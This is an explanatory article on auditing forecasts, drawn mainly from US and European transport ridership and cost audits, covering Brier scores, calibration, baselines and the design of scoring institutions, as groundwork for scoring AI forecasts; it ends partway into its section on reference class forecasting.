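# Building institutions to score AI forecasts: lessons from audits of transport forecasts

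## How a forecast is scored after the fact

A forecast audit uses a stated method to compare recorded forecasts with what happened. Researchers have audited forecasts of railway ridership, road traffic and construction cost since the 1970s, and a few governments now do so routinely. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), such as what systems will be able to do, by when and at what risk, now inform decisions too. But only scattered groups check them, and often these groups are checking their own forecasts.

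The main difficulty in scoring a forecast is that officials commit money on the strength of it years before anyone can count a passenger. Bangkok built its US$2 billion Skytrain railway for 2.5 times the traffic that came. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl 2013, first published in 2005) reports that the system ended up with platforms too long for its trains, idle cars in the depot and an operating company in financial trouble. An audit at that point can only help later projects, and often nobody can carry one out. *Measuring Inaccuracy in Travel Demand Forecasting* (Flyvbjerg 2005) notes that five, ten or more years may separate the forecast from the first count. In that time, plans to compare the two may be "simply forgotten", and many agencies lose the old forecasts.

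Melvin Webber's 1976 study of BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's new railway, was one of the first in-depth audits, according to *Traffic Forecasting Accuracy Assessment Research* from NCHRP, the US highway research programme. According to Webber's later account in Access Magazine (2016), BART's planners had forecast 258,500 daily riders for 1975, but the railway carried 131,400. Operating costs reached about 475% of forecast, according to TR News' *BART*. Webber's group at Berkeley had started collecting data before the trains ran, and one of its members, the economist Daniel McFadden, had predicted before opening that ridership would be half the official forecast.

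### Scoring a single number

Most transport forecasts are single numbers: so many riders or vehicles in the opening year. The usual measure of error is the percent difference from forecast:

(outcome − forecast) ÷ forecast × 100

If planners expect 10,000 riders and 4,900 turn up, the gap is −5,100, or −51% of the forecast. A critic could just as correctly divide the gap by the 4,900 actual riders and report that the forecast was 104% too high.

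Forecast error can be expressed as a percentage of the forecast or of the actual result. Both versions appear in the literature, sometimes for the same data. Flyvbjerg's team found that rail ridership was 51.4% below forecast on average, and also reported this as an average overestimate of 105.6%. The two versions behave differently in averages because a shortfall can't exceed 100%, whereas an overestimate has no upper limit. If two projects fall 80% and 20% short of forecast, their average shortfall is 50%, which is equivalent to a forecast 100% too high. But the individual overestimates are 400% and 25%, which average 212.5%. Dividing by the forecast is more useful to decision-makers, because they have only the forecast when they decide.

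The formula does not specify which forecast to score. Planners usually make several, and the later ones tend to be better. Project promoters therefore object to audits that use the estimate available when the decision to build was made. Flyvbjerg replies that the purpose is to learn whether that decision rested on good information, and later forecasts played no part in that decision. Flyvbjerg adds that if early forecasts were merely uncertain, they would be too high about as often as too low, but errors in rail forecasts are not balanced in this way. This second reply is sound about the direction of the errors, though early forecasts can still be expected to miss by more.

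People also disagree about which year to score. A manager at Eurotunnel, which runs the Channel Tunnel, complained that start-up years are a misleading test because traffic takes time to build. It often builds very slowly. More than five years after the tunnel opened, Eurostar trains carried 45% of the passengers forecast for the opening year, and 16 years after Britain's Humber Bridge opened, its traffic was still only about half the forecast. BART eventually passed its 1975 forecast, with about 313,000 weekday trips some thirty years after opening, but by then the district's population had grown by 34% and the network had new lines. An auditor who could choose the year afterwards could call BART a failure or a success. Flyvbjerg recommends using the first year of operation for large samples, mainly because few projects have both a forecast and a count for any later year.

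Once an auditor has errors for a group of projects, two properties of the group matter. Bias is the average error in one direction. Spread is how widely the errors scatter once that average is removed. These invented results from two forecasting offices show the difference:

| Project | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −35% | −50% |
| 2 | −32% | −25% |
| 3 | −30% | 0% |
| 4 | −28% | +30% |
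| 5 | −25% | +45% |
| Average error | −30% | 0% |
| Average size of error, ignoring sign | 30% | 30% |

Office A has a large bias and little spread. If its habits persist, a user can cut its next forecast by 30% and expect the result to be off by no more than 5% of the original number. Office B has no bias but a wide spread, so a user has no consistent error to correct, and the sensible response is to plan for a range. If an auditor published only the average error, B would look perfect because its overestimates and underestimates cancel out. The two offices would look alike if the auditor published only the average size of the errors, ignoring direction.

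Bias in this sense can have innocent causes. Office A may have slanted its numbers, but it may also have been sincerely optimistic, or its clients may have built only the projects with the highest forecasts. The errors alone don't show which explanation is right.

### Scoring a probability

Many forecasts, including most of the carefully recorded ones about AI, are probabilities. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, the forecast was not necessarily wrong. Scoring therefore needs many questions. Each question also needs a resolution, which is a decision on whether the event happened, made under rules that the organisers fixed beforehand.

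The standard measure, the Brier score, comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). It is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and the version now common for yes-or-no questions runs from 0 to 1. Brier's original version added the squared gaps for both outcomes, such as rain and no rain, so its scores are twice as large.

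Suppose two people forecast the same ten events, of which five happen. The first gives every event a 50% chance. The gap between forecast and outcome is then always 0.5, so each squared gap is 0.25, and their average, the Brier score, is also 0.25. The second gives five events 90% and the other five 10%. Four of the events at 90% happen, and so does one of those at 10%. That makes eight gaps of 0.1 and two of 0.9, so the second forecaster's score is (8 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.17, which is better because it is lower.

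Calibration, a different property, is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because half of the events given a 50% chance happened. The second is somewhat overconfident, because events given a 90% chance happened 80% of the time and those given 10% happened 20% of the time. If the second forecaster had said 80% and 20% instead, the score would have been 0.16. Forecasts of 100% and 0% would have worsened it to 0.20.

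The formula itself penalises exaggeration. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q but states p, their expected score, given that belief, is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. Statisticians call a score strictly proper if only reporting one's actual belief minimises the expected score (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*). Brier made the same point when he wrote that weathermen who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them were "fooling nobody" but themselves.

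A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing almost nothing about the question. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster is much less well calibrated, since one in five of the 10% forecasts comes true, but their forecast is more useful. The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly ranks the second forecaster ahead, with about 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the first.

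### Baselines

Those conclave scores look much better than the 0.17 in the earlier example, but one of them belongs to a forecaster who knows nothing about the candidates. Anyone who keeps giving rare events low probabilities will get low Brier scores. A score therefore means little without comparison to a baseline, the score that a simple rule would have earned on the same questions.

A high accuracy rate can be misleading when the event being forecast is rare. In 1884 Lieutenant John Finley of the US Army issued 2,803 forecasts, 100 of which called for a tornado, and claimed an accuracy of between 95.6% and 98.6%. Forecasting "no tornadoes" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time, according to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*.

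Meteorologists use the word skill for the improvement over a baseline, and calculate it as 1 minus the forecaster's score divided by the baseline's score. Brier's paper includes ten real rain forecasts that scored 0.19 on its doubled scale. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain, the average rate, on all ten occasions would have scored 0.42, so the forecaster's skill was a little over one half. In the invented example, the forecaster who scored 0.17 had a skill of about one third, compared with a baseline of always giving 50%.

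For quantities that change over time, the usual baselines are "no change" and "the trend continues". A forecast that looks poor can still beat them. Swedish national forecasts since the early 1990s predicted that car traffic would grow by around 1.5% a year, when the actual rate was around 0.8%. Yet according to a study that NCHRP summarises, the models behind Sweden's forecasts generally did better than a trendline drawn at the time. Forecasters with good reputations can also fail to beat the baselines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in a 2022 tournament on global risks, individual experts and proven forecasters failed to beat either baseline on the questions that had resolved.

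"The trend continues" also needs a definition. If a test score rises from 20 to 40 in a year, a straight line gives 60 for the next year and steady doubling gives 80. An auditor who picks between them after seeing the result can make the same forecaster look skilled or unskilled. A new railway has no traffic history to extend, so the auditor has to look to similar projects elsewhere.

Scores from different sets of questions are not comparable, even with the same formula, and the choice of questions determines much of what a ranking measures. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a set with 50 even-odds questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who is perfect on the rare events but no better than the base rate on the rest scores about 0.125. One who has no insight into the rare events but improves on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15 scores about 0.1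 and ranks higher.

### The five parts of a scoring institution

None of this arithmetic needs more than a spreadsheet. Missing records, and record-keepers with a stake in the answer, are much harder to deal with. A body that is to score forecasts year after year needs five things:

1. A complete archive. Someone has to save each forecast when it informs a decision, together with its assumptions, and keep the embarrassing ones. Flyvbjerg's team considered 485 transport projects and found usable data for 210. Managers of badly forecast projects have reason to withhold their figures, so Flyvbjerg expects samples of this kind to look more accurate than forecasts really are.

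2. Outcomes defined in advance. The rules should name what counts, on what date and from which source. One question that Wang and colleagues use asks whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed 0.6%, and names the official statistical release that decides it. Of the projects that Flyvbjerg's team rejected, 124 fell out because earlier researchers had calculated the error in some incompatible way.

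3. A scorer independent of the forecaster. Flyvbjerg quotes an experienced researcher in a large European country who warned against relying on a national railway's answers to a questionnaire. Given several old forecasts to choose from, the railway would be tempted to supply the one that suited it best. The researcher's advice was to get the original documents from the transport ministry's archives.

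4. Publication. Outsiders need the forecasts, the outcomes and the method in order to repeat the calculation. Private operators often keep traffic counts from competitors, and public and private owners alike may hold back figures that would make a project look bad.

5. A consequence. A score should be able to change something, such as the method in use, the next estimate or whom officials consult. The US hurricane forecasting programme runs experimental methods alongside the official ones on the same data, and promotes those that prove more accurate and also beat simpler, cheaper methods. NCHRP reports a 10% improvement in forecasts of storm track and intensity within five years. Better data and faster computers presumably account for part of that, but the scores determined which methods went into use.

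NCHRP searched for recurring programmes that compare predictions with outcomes and found only three well-known ones: the hurricane programme, England's evaluations of new roads, and the before-and-after studies the US government requires for transit projects it helps fund.

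## US federal transit projects: four audits in thirty years

The US government helps pay for many new city railways and busways through a competition now called the Capital Investment Grants programme. Transit authorities and other local sponsors apply with forecasts of their projects' costs and ridership. The Federal Transit Administration, part of the US Department of Transportation, uses those forecasts to rate the applications and recommend projects to Congress. Sponsors therefore gain from forecasting high ridership and low costs, and the agency looks better if the projects it recommended turn out as promised.

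The agency and its parent department have audited these forecasts four times, in studies dated 1990, 2003, 2007 and 2020. According to the latest, the Federal Transit Administration's *Predicted Versus Actual Impacts of Capital Investment Grants Projects* (2020), the average project carried 42% of its forecast riders in the first group and 92% in the latest. Forecasts for the typical project clearly improved between the first group and the second. It is harder to tell whether they have improved since then, because in 2020 the agency changed which forecast it scored.

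### The four studies

Don Pickrell did the first study for the Department of Transportation in 1990. It covered ten of the earliest projects built with federal money: four heavy rail systems, four light rail lines and two downtown people movers (small automated trains). None of the sponsors had built such a system before. Nine of the ten carried less than half the riders forecast at the planning stage, and the tenth, Washington's Metro, carried 72%.

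The ten ratios of actual to forecast ridership in Pickrell's study average about 35%. The 42% that the agency now quotes comes from a recount by Lewis-Workman, White and colleagues in the third of the four audits, *The Predicted and Actual Impacts of New Starts Projects* (2008, but dated 2007 in its title). They used the latest comparable ridership they could find, often from well after the forecast year. Ridership on Portland's first light rail line had risen from 46% of its forecast to 76%, and Sacramento's from 29% to 60%, while that of Detroit's people mover had fallen from 17% to 9%. Final costs for the nine projects with usable estimates averaged 77% above those estimates, or about 50% after adjusting for inflation.

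For the second study, in 2003, agency staff and consultants examined 21 projects that had opened since the ones Pickrell studied. They searched old planning and environmental reports for the forecasts and asked the transit authorities for recent ridership figures. Nineteen projects had usable ridership forecasts, and the average project reached 67% of its forecast. After adjusting for inflation, costs were 21% higher than the planning estimate and 7% higher than the estimate in the grant agreement, the contract that commits the federal money.

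Lewis-Workman and White's group repeated the audit for another 21 projects, 18 of which had usable ridership forecasts. The average project reached 72% of its forecast, which the group did not consider a significant improvement on 2003. Costs averaged 40% more than the planning estimate and 6% more than the grant-agreement estimate. Together, the projects exceeded their grant-agreement estimates by $1.54 billion, of which $948 million came from one railway, Tren Urbano in San Juan, Puerto Rico. It was carrying about 27,600 riders a day against a forecast of 114,500.

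The 2020 study covered 29 projects that opened between 2007 and 2015. For 27 of them, the agency had both a ridership forecast and a count of riders from onboard surveys about two years after opening. Ridership on 13 of the 27 was within 20% of forecast. Ridership averaged 92% of forecast, but ranged from 33% on a Houston light rail line to 159% on one in Norfolk, Virginia. Total construction cost was 2% below the grant-agreement estimates.

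### From occasional study to legal duty

The early auditors had to work with whatever documents had survived. In 2003 they could not find ridership forecasts for a Denver busway or for Seattle's downtown bus tunnel. The third study had to leave out three Chicago commuter lines because their planners had forecast only the number of new riders. Even where a forecast survived, the documents seldom showed why it had gone wrong.

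In 2001 the agency began to require a "before-and-after study" as a condition of each full funding grant agreement, and Congress put the requirement into law in 2005. The sponsor must collect data before construction starts, preserve its forecasts from each stage of planning, and survey riders about two years after opening. It then compares the project's actual scope, service, costs and ridership with the forecasts and explains the differences. The preserved forecasts divide riders by the districts they travel between, the purpose of the trip and how they reach the station. This lets an analyst find out which groups of riders were smaller than predicted, and catch a forecast whose total was right only because two large errors cancelled out.

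The 2005 law also required the agency to report every year on the accuracy of the contractors who prepare the forecasts. Congress hoped that sponsors would consult these reports when hiring. The Federal Transit Administration's *Contractor Performance Assessment Report* (2007) named the firm or public body responsible for each forecast in six projects. None of the six had been built, so the report included no scores. Its appendix contains the 2003 audit.

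The Federal Transit Administration had already noticed a problem with the scheme. It rated projects on a long-range forecast, typically for about 20 years ahead, but planned to judge contractors on a forecast for the opening year. It said this gave contractors and sponsors an "incentive to produce low opening year forecasts and high long-range forecasts". A commuter railway in Orlando, Florida, seemed to be an example. Its consultant appeared to have cut the opening-year forecast by 55% on top of the reduction that a smaller population would justify, and the agency asked for an explanation. By the time of the grant agreement, the sponsor was forecasting 4,300 daily riders in the opening year and 7,400 in the long run for the first part of the line, which actually attracted 3,200 daily riders.

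In the early 2000s the agency introduced Summit, a program that breaks down the time savings a sponsor's travel model predicts. Until then reviewers had treated most models as black boxes, and Summit exposed many results that made no sense. The agency also began to require surveys of existing riders, so reviewers could test whether a model reproduced the trips people were already making.

In 2013 the Federal Transit Administration released the Simplified Trips-on-Project Software (STOPS). Sponsors had sometimes needed two years to build or update a model of their own region. STOPS uses national data, such as census tables on commuting, and can produce a forecast in a few weeks. The agency used the before-and-after studies to calibrate STOPS to ridership on completed projects. This calibration helps most in cities that have never built a railway and so have no results of their own to learn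 from. In the same year the agency stopped requiring a 20-year forecast. It now asks how many people would ride the project under current conditions, so sponsors no longer have to predict where people will live and work decades later.

It is hard to say how much any of this improved the results. STOPS cannot have contributed to the 92%, because every grant agreement in the 2020 study dates from 2012 or earlier. Pickrell's study cannot explain all of the first improvement either, because the Federal Transit Administration found that better forecasts had begun to appear well before he published. Of 13 projects whose planning reports dated from 1982 to 1990, six came within 20% of their forecasts.

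The agency attributed that early progress to experience, closer public scrutiny under environmental law, cheaper computing and better models. The models improved partly because of the earlier research on BART. McFadden used data from that research to develop methods for estimating how likely a traveller is to choose a train over a car or bus, and forecasters adopted those methods during the 1980s.

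The mix of projects also changed. All ten in the first study were the first of their kind in their cities, compared with 10 of 21 in the second and 2 of 21 in the third. Extensions are easier to forecast because planners can observe the existing line. In the 2003 study, ridership forecasts for first systems missed by 47% on average, and forecasts for later projects missed by 35%. Some of the early gain may therefore have come from projects that were easier to forecast. The 2020 group included nine first systems, so an easier mix is unlikely to explain its higher score.

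### Average project or total riders

The agency's main figures give every project equal weight, so a small bus line counts as much as a subway. Dividing total actual ridership by total forecast ridership gives 55%, 57%, 59% and 83% for the four studies. This ratio barely changed between the first study and the third. Lewis-Workman and White's group noted that federally funded projects had delivered 50% to 60% of their total predicted ridership since the 1970s.

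A single large project can dominate these totals. Washington's Metro carried more than 60% of the first group's riders and, after the recount, had reached 76% of its forecast. The other nine projects carried only 38% of their combined forecast, so the flat totals understate the improvement between 1990 and 2003. In the 2020 group, the Washington Metro extension towards Dulles airport had the largest forecast, 69,600 riders, but drew 32,100. It accounts for about half of the group's total shortfall, and excluding it raises the group's ridership from 83% to 90% of forecast.

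Someone deciding how far to trust the next sponsor's forecast needs the average across projects, while a treasury checking how many of the promised riders its money bought needs the total.

### The effect of a changed yardstick

The earlier studies scored long-range forecasts. The 2020 study scored forecasts for the opening year, as they stood when the agency signed the grant agreement. The Federal Transit Administration acknowledged that opening-year forecasts are inherently more accurate, since less can change in five or ten years than in twenty. It still listed the shift to opening-year forecasts among the reasons forecasting had improved, although forecasting over a shorter period doesn't make forecasters more skilled.

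The agency also printed long-range forecasts for 24 projects, so anyone can repeat the calculation with them. The average project carried 56% of the riders in its long-range forecast, and the combined figure is also 56%. None of the 24 had reached its long-range forecast, and only three were within 20% of it. The gap between the two kinds of forecast remains when the same projects are compared. The 23 projects that have both averaged 91% of their opening-year forecasts and 55% of their long-range ones. For example, a bus line on Euclid Avenue in Cleveland carried 14,300 daily riders, which was 106% of its opening-year forecast and 37% of its long-range one.

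This calculation is unfair to the forecasters in one way, because the years they were forecasting had not yet arrived. The long-range forecasts for three of the projects, in Orlando, Salt Lake City and Minneapolis–St Paul, were for 2030, about 14 to 17 years after the riders were due to be surveyed. Ridership might have grown by then.

The earlier auditors had the same difficulty and used estimates. When the forecast year was still in the future, they took the latest count and assumed it would keep growing at the rate of the city's whole transit system. In 2003 this made little difference, because 16 of the 19 forecasts were for 2005 or earlier. In the third study, all but one of the forecast years were still in the future, and the adjustment raised average ridership from 59% of forecast to the published 72%. The lower figure counts only actual riders, while the higher one includes riders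 the auditors expected by 2010, 2015 or 2020. The highest score in that study, 217%, was for a pair of Salt Lake City light rail extensions. They carried 13,999 people a day, which the auditors assumed would grow by 3% a year to 21,811 in 2020.

The table compares the published averages with averages based only on riders already counted. A range shows the results from two forecasts, one from early planning and one from just before final design.

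| Study | Average project, as published in 2020 | All riders combined | Average project, counted riders against long-range forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 42% | 55% | 35% originally, 42% after the recount |
| 2003 | 67% | 57% | 64–65% |
| 2007 | 72% | 59% | 59–61% |
| 2020 | 92% | 83% | 56% |

The last column shows no progress after 2003, but each later study compared ridership with forecasts for years further ahead, which makes the later forecasts look worse. As a rough correction, if the 2020 group's ridership grew by 2% a year for 15 years, its average would rise from 56% to 75%, close to the adjusted 72% in the third study. Growth of 3%, the most that the third study allowed, would raise it to 87%, and no growth would leave it at 56%. So long-range forecasts may have improved somewhat after 2007, or not at all. The 92% opening-year result doesn't show which, because the agency has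 no earlier opening-year results to compare it with.

There is a good case for scoring the opening year, as Flyvbjerg recommends for large samples, because it compares a forecast with actual ridership, whereas the third study compared one projection with another. But an audit should also score the forecast that influenced the decision, and the 2020 study is weaker on this point. The Federal Transit Administration said it chose forecasts from the grant agreement because they were the basis for its commitment to the project. At the time, though, it rated projects only on long-range forecasts. The agency also said that opening-year forecasts received less scrutiny and that some sponsors treated them as an afterthought.

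When a sponsor made the forecast also matters, though less. Seventeen projects have opening-year forecasts from both the start of preliminary engineering, when the design is still rough, and the grant agreement. Their actual ridership averaged 80% of the earlier forecast and 87% of the later one. Sponsors lowered some forecasts sharply between the two stages. The forecast for a streetcar line in Portland was cut from 8,100 riders to 3,900, and the line then attracted 2,500.

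The stage at which an estimate was made matters much more for construction costs. The agency's comparison of the four studies measured the 1990 projects against estimates from the start of preliminary engineering, but all the later projects against estimates from the grant agreement. In total, the 2020 group cost 2% less than estimated at the grant agreement, but 34% more than estimated at the start of preliminary engineering. The average project in that group cost 54% more than its early estimate, and the median project cost 18% more. A Hartford busway that went from $88 million to $546 million and a Pittsburgh light rail link that went from $110 million to $514 million raised the average. The 1990 projects had cost 105% more in total than their early estimates, so cost forecasting improved, but by less than the agency's comparison suggests.

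A grant-agreement estimate also works partly as a budget. By then the sponsor has settled the design and set aside money for surprises, and it must pay for any later overrun without federal help. If costs threaten to rise before the agreement, the sponsor can shrink the project. Pittsburgh had planned to rebuild 12 miles of light rail for about $401 million at later prices. It cut the project to 5.5 miles just before the agreement and spent $385 million, which the third audit recorded as 6% over the grant-agreement estimate. Lewis-Workman and White's group left the project out of the comparison with early estimates because its scope had changed too much. That was reasonable for a test of cost estimating, but Pittsburgh still spent nearly the original amount to rebuild less than half the planned length.

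The same authors called the local choice of a route and type of transit, made at the end of early planning, the most critical decision in the process. Forecasts from the grant agreement come years too late to inform it.

### Outside review and late studies

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has a legal duty to review the grant programme every two years. In GAO's *Capital Investment Grants Program* (2023), its auditors put the four studies on a common scale:

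| Study | Projects with costs within 10% of forecast | Projects with ridership within 20% of forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0% | 0% |
| 2003 | 57% | 32% |
| 2007 | 67% | 11% |
| 2020 | 86% | 48% |

They concluded that cost forecasts had improved over time, and that ridership forecasts had improved less and "not consistently". For the 2007 group, the transit agency puts the share of projects within 20% of their ridership forecast at 33%, while GAO puts it at 11%. Both figures can be reproduced from the third study, in which two of 18 projects were within 20% based on the riders counted at the time, and six were after the adjustment for future growth. GAO's figures still don't all use the same measure, because its 48% is based on opening-year forecasts.

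GAO also examined eight projects that had opened between 2016 and 2021. Sponsors normally finish their before-and-after studies within about five years of opening, but by April 2023 only two studies were finished, for light rail extensions in Seattle and Charlotte. Both projects had cost less to build than predicted, by 14% and 9%, and both carried about 30% fewer riders than forecast, which the sponsors blamed on optimistic assumptions in their travel models. Both also cost more to run than expected, Smart Cities Dive reported. Two projects are too few to overturn the 92%, but they are a reason not to assume that the next group will do as well.

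The other six sponsors were still collecting data or had not started. One of the unfinished studies concerned the first phase of New York's Second Avenue Subway, which had opened more than six years earlier. All eight sponsors reported that ridership had collapsed at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and most had seen only a slow recovery as people went on working from home. A count taken two years after a line opened in 2019 or 2020 therefore mostly measures the effect of the pandemic. An auditor who scores it as an ordinary miss will blame the forecaster for an event that hardly anyone was asked to predict, but leaving it out means losing several years of evidence. The long-range forecasts for 2020 and later years have the same problem.

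The delay has also held up the evaluation of STOPS. GAO reported that at least 85% of current projects had used the software, but the Federal Transit Administration had not yet evaluated its forecasts and was waiting for enough before-and-after studies. San Diego's Mid-Coast line, one of the six unfinished cases, had relied on it. The agency therefore adopted STOPS across most of its programme a decade before it could score the software's forecasts for new projects. Calibrating the software on past projects gives some assurance, but a model usually fits the data used to build it better than it predicts new cases.

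More recent evidence is scarce. GAO's *Capital Investment Grants Program* (2025) covered the help that the Federal Transit Administration (FTA) gives applicants, and GAO did not set out to assess forecast accuracy. As of August 2026, the newest studies on FTA's *Before and After Studies of New Starts Projects* page were from 2021.

### An agency auditing its own programme

No law requires the four large comparisons. The agency produces one when it has enough before-and-after studies and staff to spare, and 13 years passed between the third and the fourth. It also decides which forecasts to score and which average to put first. In 2020 it put 92% first, the most flattering figure available, when other choices could have given 83% or 56%. This may not have been deliberate. The agency explained its choices, disclosed the weakness of the opening-year forecasts and published the figures a reader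 needs to reach a less favourable result.

That openness does much to make up for the lack of independence. It also lets outsiders catch ordinary mistakes. The 2020 study reports that the first group's total costs exceeded predictions by 205%, but the totals in its table, $9.3 billion against a predicted $4.6 billion, give 105%. If the agency had published only its conclusions, outsiders could not have corrected this error or noticed how much the results depended on the choice of forecast.

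The explanations of the errors deserve less trust than the counts, because they come mainly from the sponsors, who made or commissioned the forecasts. Fourteen projects in the 2020 study missed their ridership forecasts by more than 20%. Sponsors blamed population and employment assumptions in seven cases and the properties of the travel model in five, and admitted to poor quality control in two. The list of causes does not include strategic misrepresentation, the deliberate slanting of a forecast to win approval or money, but a sponsor that hopes to apply again would be unlikely to volunteer it. The data also cannot rule out a selection effect, because the agency follows up only the projects it funded, and high forecasts helped projects win funding.

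The next comparison will have to deal with another kind of forecast. Since 2013, sponsors have estimated ridership as if the project were already open, so in a growing city actual ridership may exceed the estimate through population growth alone. Sponsors can still submit 10-year or 20-year forecasts too, but they no longer have to. If few do, the agency won't be able to extend the series that began in 1990.

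## The study of 210 transport projects and Britain's optimism corrections

The largest of the American transit audits covered 29 projects, all from the same funding programme. In 2005 Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl, then at Aalborg University in Denmark, compared forecast and actual traffic on 210 projects in 14 countries. They concluded that rail forecasts were usually much too high, that road forecasts had large errors in both directions, and that neither had improved in 30 years. They blamed much of the rail error on deliberate slanting, but others dispute this.

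By then the British government had hired Flyvbjerg to work out what percentage officials should add to the estimated cost of new roads and railways. Officials still add these percentages, known as uplifts, but there is little published evidence that they have made estimates more accurate.

### Errors on rail and road

The 27 rail and 183 road projects date from 1969 to 1998 and cost about US$59 billion at 2004 prices. The team gathered figures for 31 of them itself, mainly large European projects, and took the rest from nine earlier studies. Those studies include Webber's on BART and Pickrell's on federally funded transit, so the rail results partly repeat the American evidence and do not independently confirm it. The team accepted only original traffic counts and rejected 151 projects because earlier researchers had adjusted the counts. The American auditors made a similar adjustment in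 their third study, when they added riders they expected in later years.

| | Rail, without two outliers (25) | Rail, all projects (27) | Road (183) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference from forecast | −51.4% | −39.5% | +9.5% |
| Standard deviation (a measure of spread), in percentage points | 28.1 | 52.4 | 44.3 |
| Share of projects off by more than 20% | 84% | 85% | 50% |
| Share of projects off by more than 40% | 72% | 74% | 25% |

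People often quote the study as showing that rail forecasts were 106% too high, which is the 51.4% shortfall expressed as a percentage of actual rather than forecast ridership. That figure excludes two lines in Karlsruhe, Germany, which averaged about twice their forecast ridership and which the team treated as statistical outliers. Including them lowers the overestimate to 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 23% to 151%. The study reports both results. The figure without the two lines better describes a typical railway, but the figure with them is more relevant to a government that pays for many railways, because its results will include unusual successes.

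More than nine in ten of the other 25 rail forecasts were too high, and none was more than 20% too low. Road errors were more balanced, with 28% of projects drawing over 20% more traffic than forecast and 21% drawing over 20% less. The rail forecasts therefore had a large bias, like those of the invented Office A, while the road forecasts had a small bias and a wide spread, like Office B's.

The team found no sign of improvement over time. The evidence for rail is weak, because 27 projects over three decades are too few to rule out a moderate trend, and American transit forecasts were already improving in the 1980s. Road forecasts seemed to get worse, but only in Denmark, where the average error grew from 3% to 55% between the late 1970s and the late 1980s. Danish traffic had fallen after the oil price rises of 1973 and 1979. Forecasters adjusted their models to what they thought was a lasting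 change, and then traffic boomed. The political scientist William Ascher called this mistake "assumption drag": keeping an assumption after the data have contradicted it.

Errors in cost forecasts made the errors in traffic forecasts more serious. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) reports that costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for railways, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads, after adjusting for inflation. If a railway costs 45% more than forecast and carries 51% fewer passengers, the cost per passenger is about three times what the forecasts implied.

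### Error, optimism or deception

Technical error, from poor data or imperfect models, could explain the fairly balanced road errors but not the one-sided rail errors. The rail errors could come from optimism bias, the sincere belief that one's own project will go better than similar ones did, or from strategic misrepresentation by promoters who want money. They could also come from a selection effect, if funders chose the projects with the highest forecasts.

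Flyvbjerg and colleagues favoured deception as the explanation for inflated rail forecasts. Rail promoters usually compete harder for public money than road builders do, so they gain more from a flattering forecast. The forecasts had also not visibly improved in thirty years, which suggested to the team that promoters had learned that high forecasts help them win funding.

For more direct evidence, the team collected the reasons people had given for forecast errors on 234 projects, 26 of them railways. Deliberate slanting was the second most common reason given for rail, after mistakes about where passengers would travel. For roads, people mostly cited mistakes about how many trips people would make and how land would develop. But the team asked managers directly about only 16 projects. The reasons for the other 218 came from published studies, and the team could not fully separate what managers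 had admitted from what researchers had concluded.

One of those researchers was Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar who had already accused planners of dishonesty in a 1989 article, *When Planners Lie with Numbers*. Wachs argued that the most effective planner is sometimes one who can "cloak advocacy in the guise of scientific or technical rationality". Flyvbjerg and colleagues support their interpretation by citing Wachs and two of Flyvbjerg's own earlier works, so the agreement between these sources is weaker evidence than it looks.

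Of those two works, *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) contains more detailed evidence, drawn from interviews with 13 British officials, consultants and project managers. At the time, the national government paid the full cost of most major local schemes, and it had never cancelled one for overrunning after approving its business case. One interviewee said the aim was to "pass the test". A planner said that planners often know a budget is too low, but that councillors and private firms don't want to hear it because high costs reduce the chance of national funding. A project manager said that people certainly tried to make projects look as good as possible, then qualified this by saying that nobody sat around a table plotting, but everyone knew that they were competing and that few people were checking the costs.

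Most of the 13 interviewees thought routine explained the biased numbers more than any intent to cheat did, though almost all saw some deliberate exploitation. Six of them worked for the department that commissioned the research, and none was a local politician, so the group may not represent the people it described. Still, the interviews suggest how honest planners could produce biased numbers, since a council that costed its tram realistically risked losing the grant to one that had not.

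Others reject the charge of deception or qualify it. The American Public Transit Association, a trade body, answered Pickrell's 1990 audit with a report, *Off Track*, claiming that forecasts were improving. The later federal audits partly support this claim. Changes of plan are another innocent explanation, at least for cost overruns, since an enlarged station will cost more than an honest estimate for the smaller one. De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021) agreed in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* that such changes often cause large overruns, but warned against accepting them as an excuse, because a funder can foresee that plans will change and allow for it.

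The sample may also be biased. Flyvbjerg expects that withheld figures make forecasters look more accurate than they were. But researchers also like to write about failures, which could bias the sample the other way, and one of the team's nine sources was Peter Hall's 1980 book *Great Planning Disasters*. The team found no statistical difference between its own data and the data from earlier studies, but with so few railways, a test could easily miss a real difference.

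Flyvbjerg and colleagues went further than their evidence when they wrote that the rail errors were so large and consistent that they pointed to "intent and not error". Promoters gained from inflated forecasts and some planners knew the numbers were wrong, but nobody has shown how much of the 51% shortfall came from dishonesty.

The team recommended a statistical correction for planners who want to be accurate. For planners who prefer a forecast that wins approval, it proposed outside pressure, including independent review, publication of forecasts, private investors who risk at least a third of the capital, and professional or even criminal penalties for persistent deception.

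### How reference class forecasting works

The statistical correction, reference class forecasting, is based on research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They found that people underestimate how much a plan will cost and how long it will take because they focus on its details and neglect how similar plans turned out.

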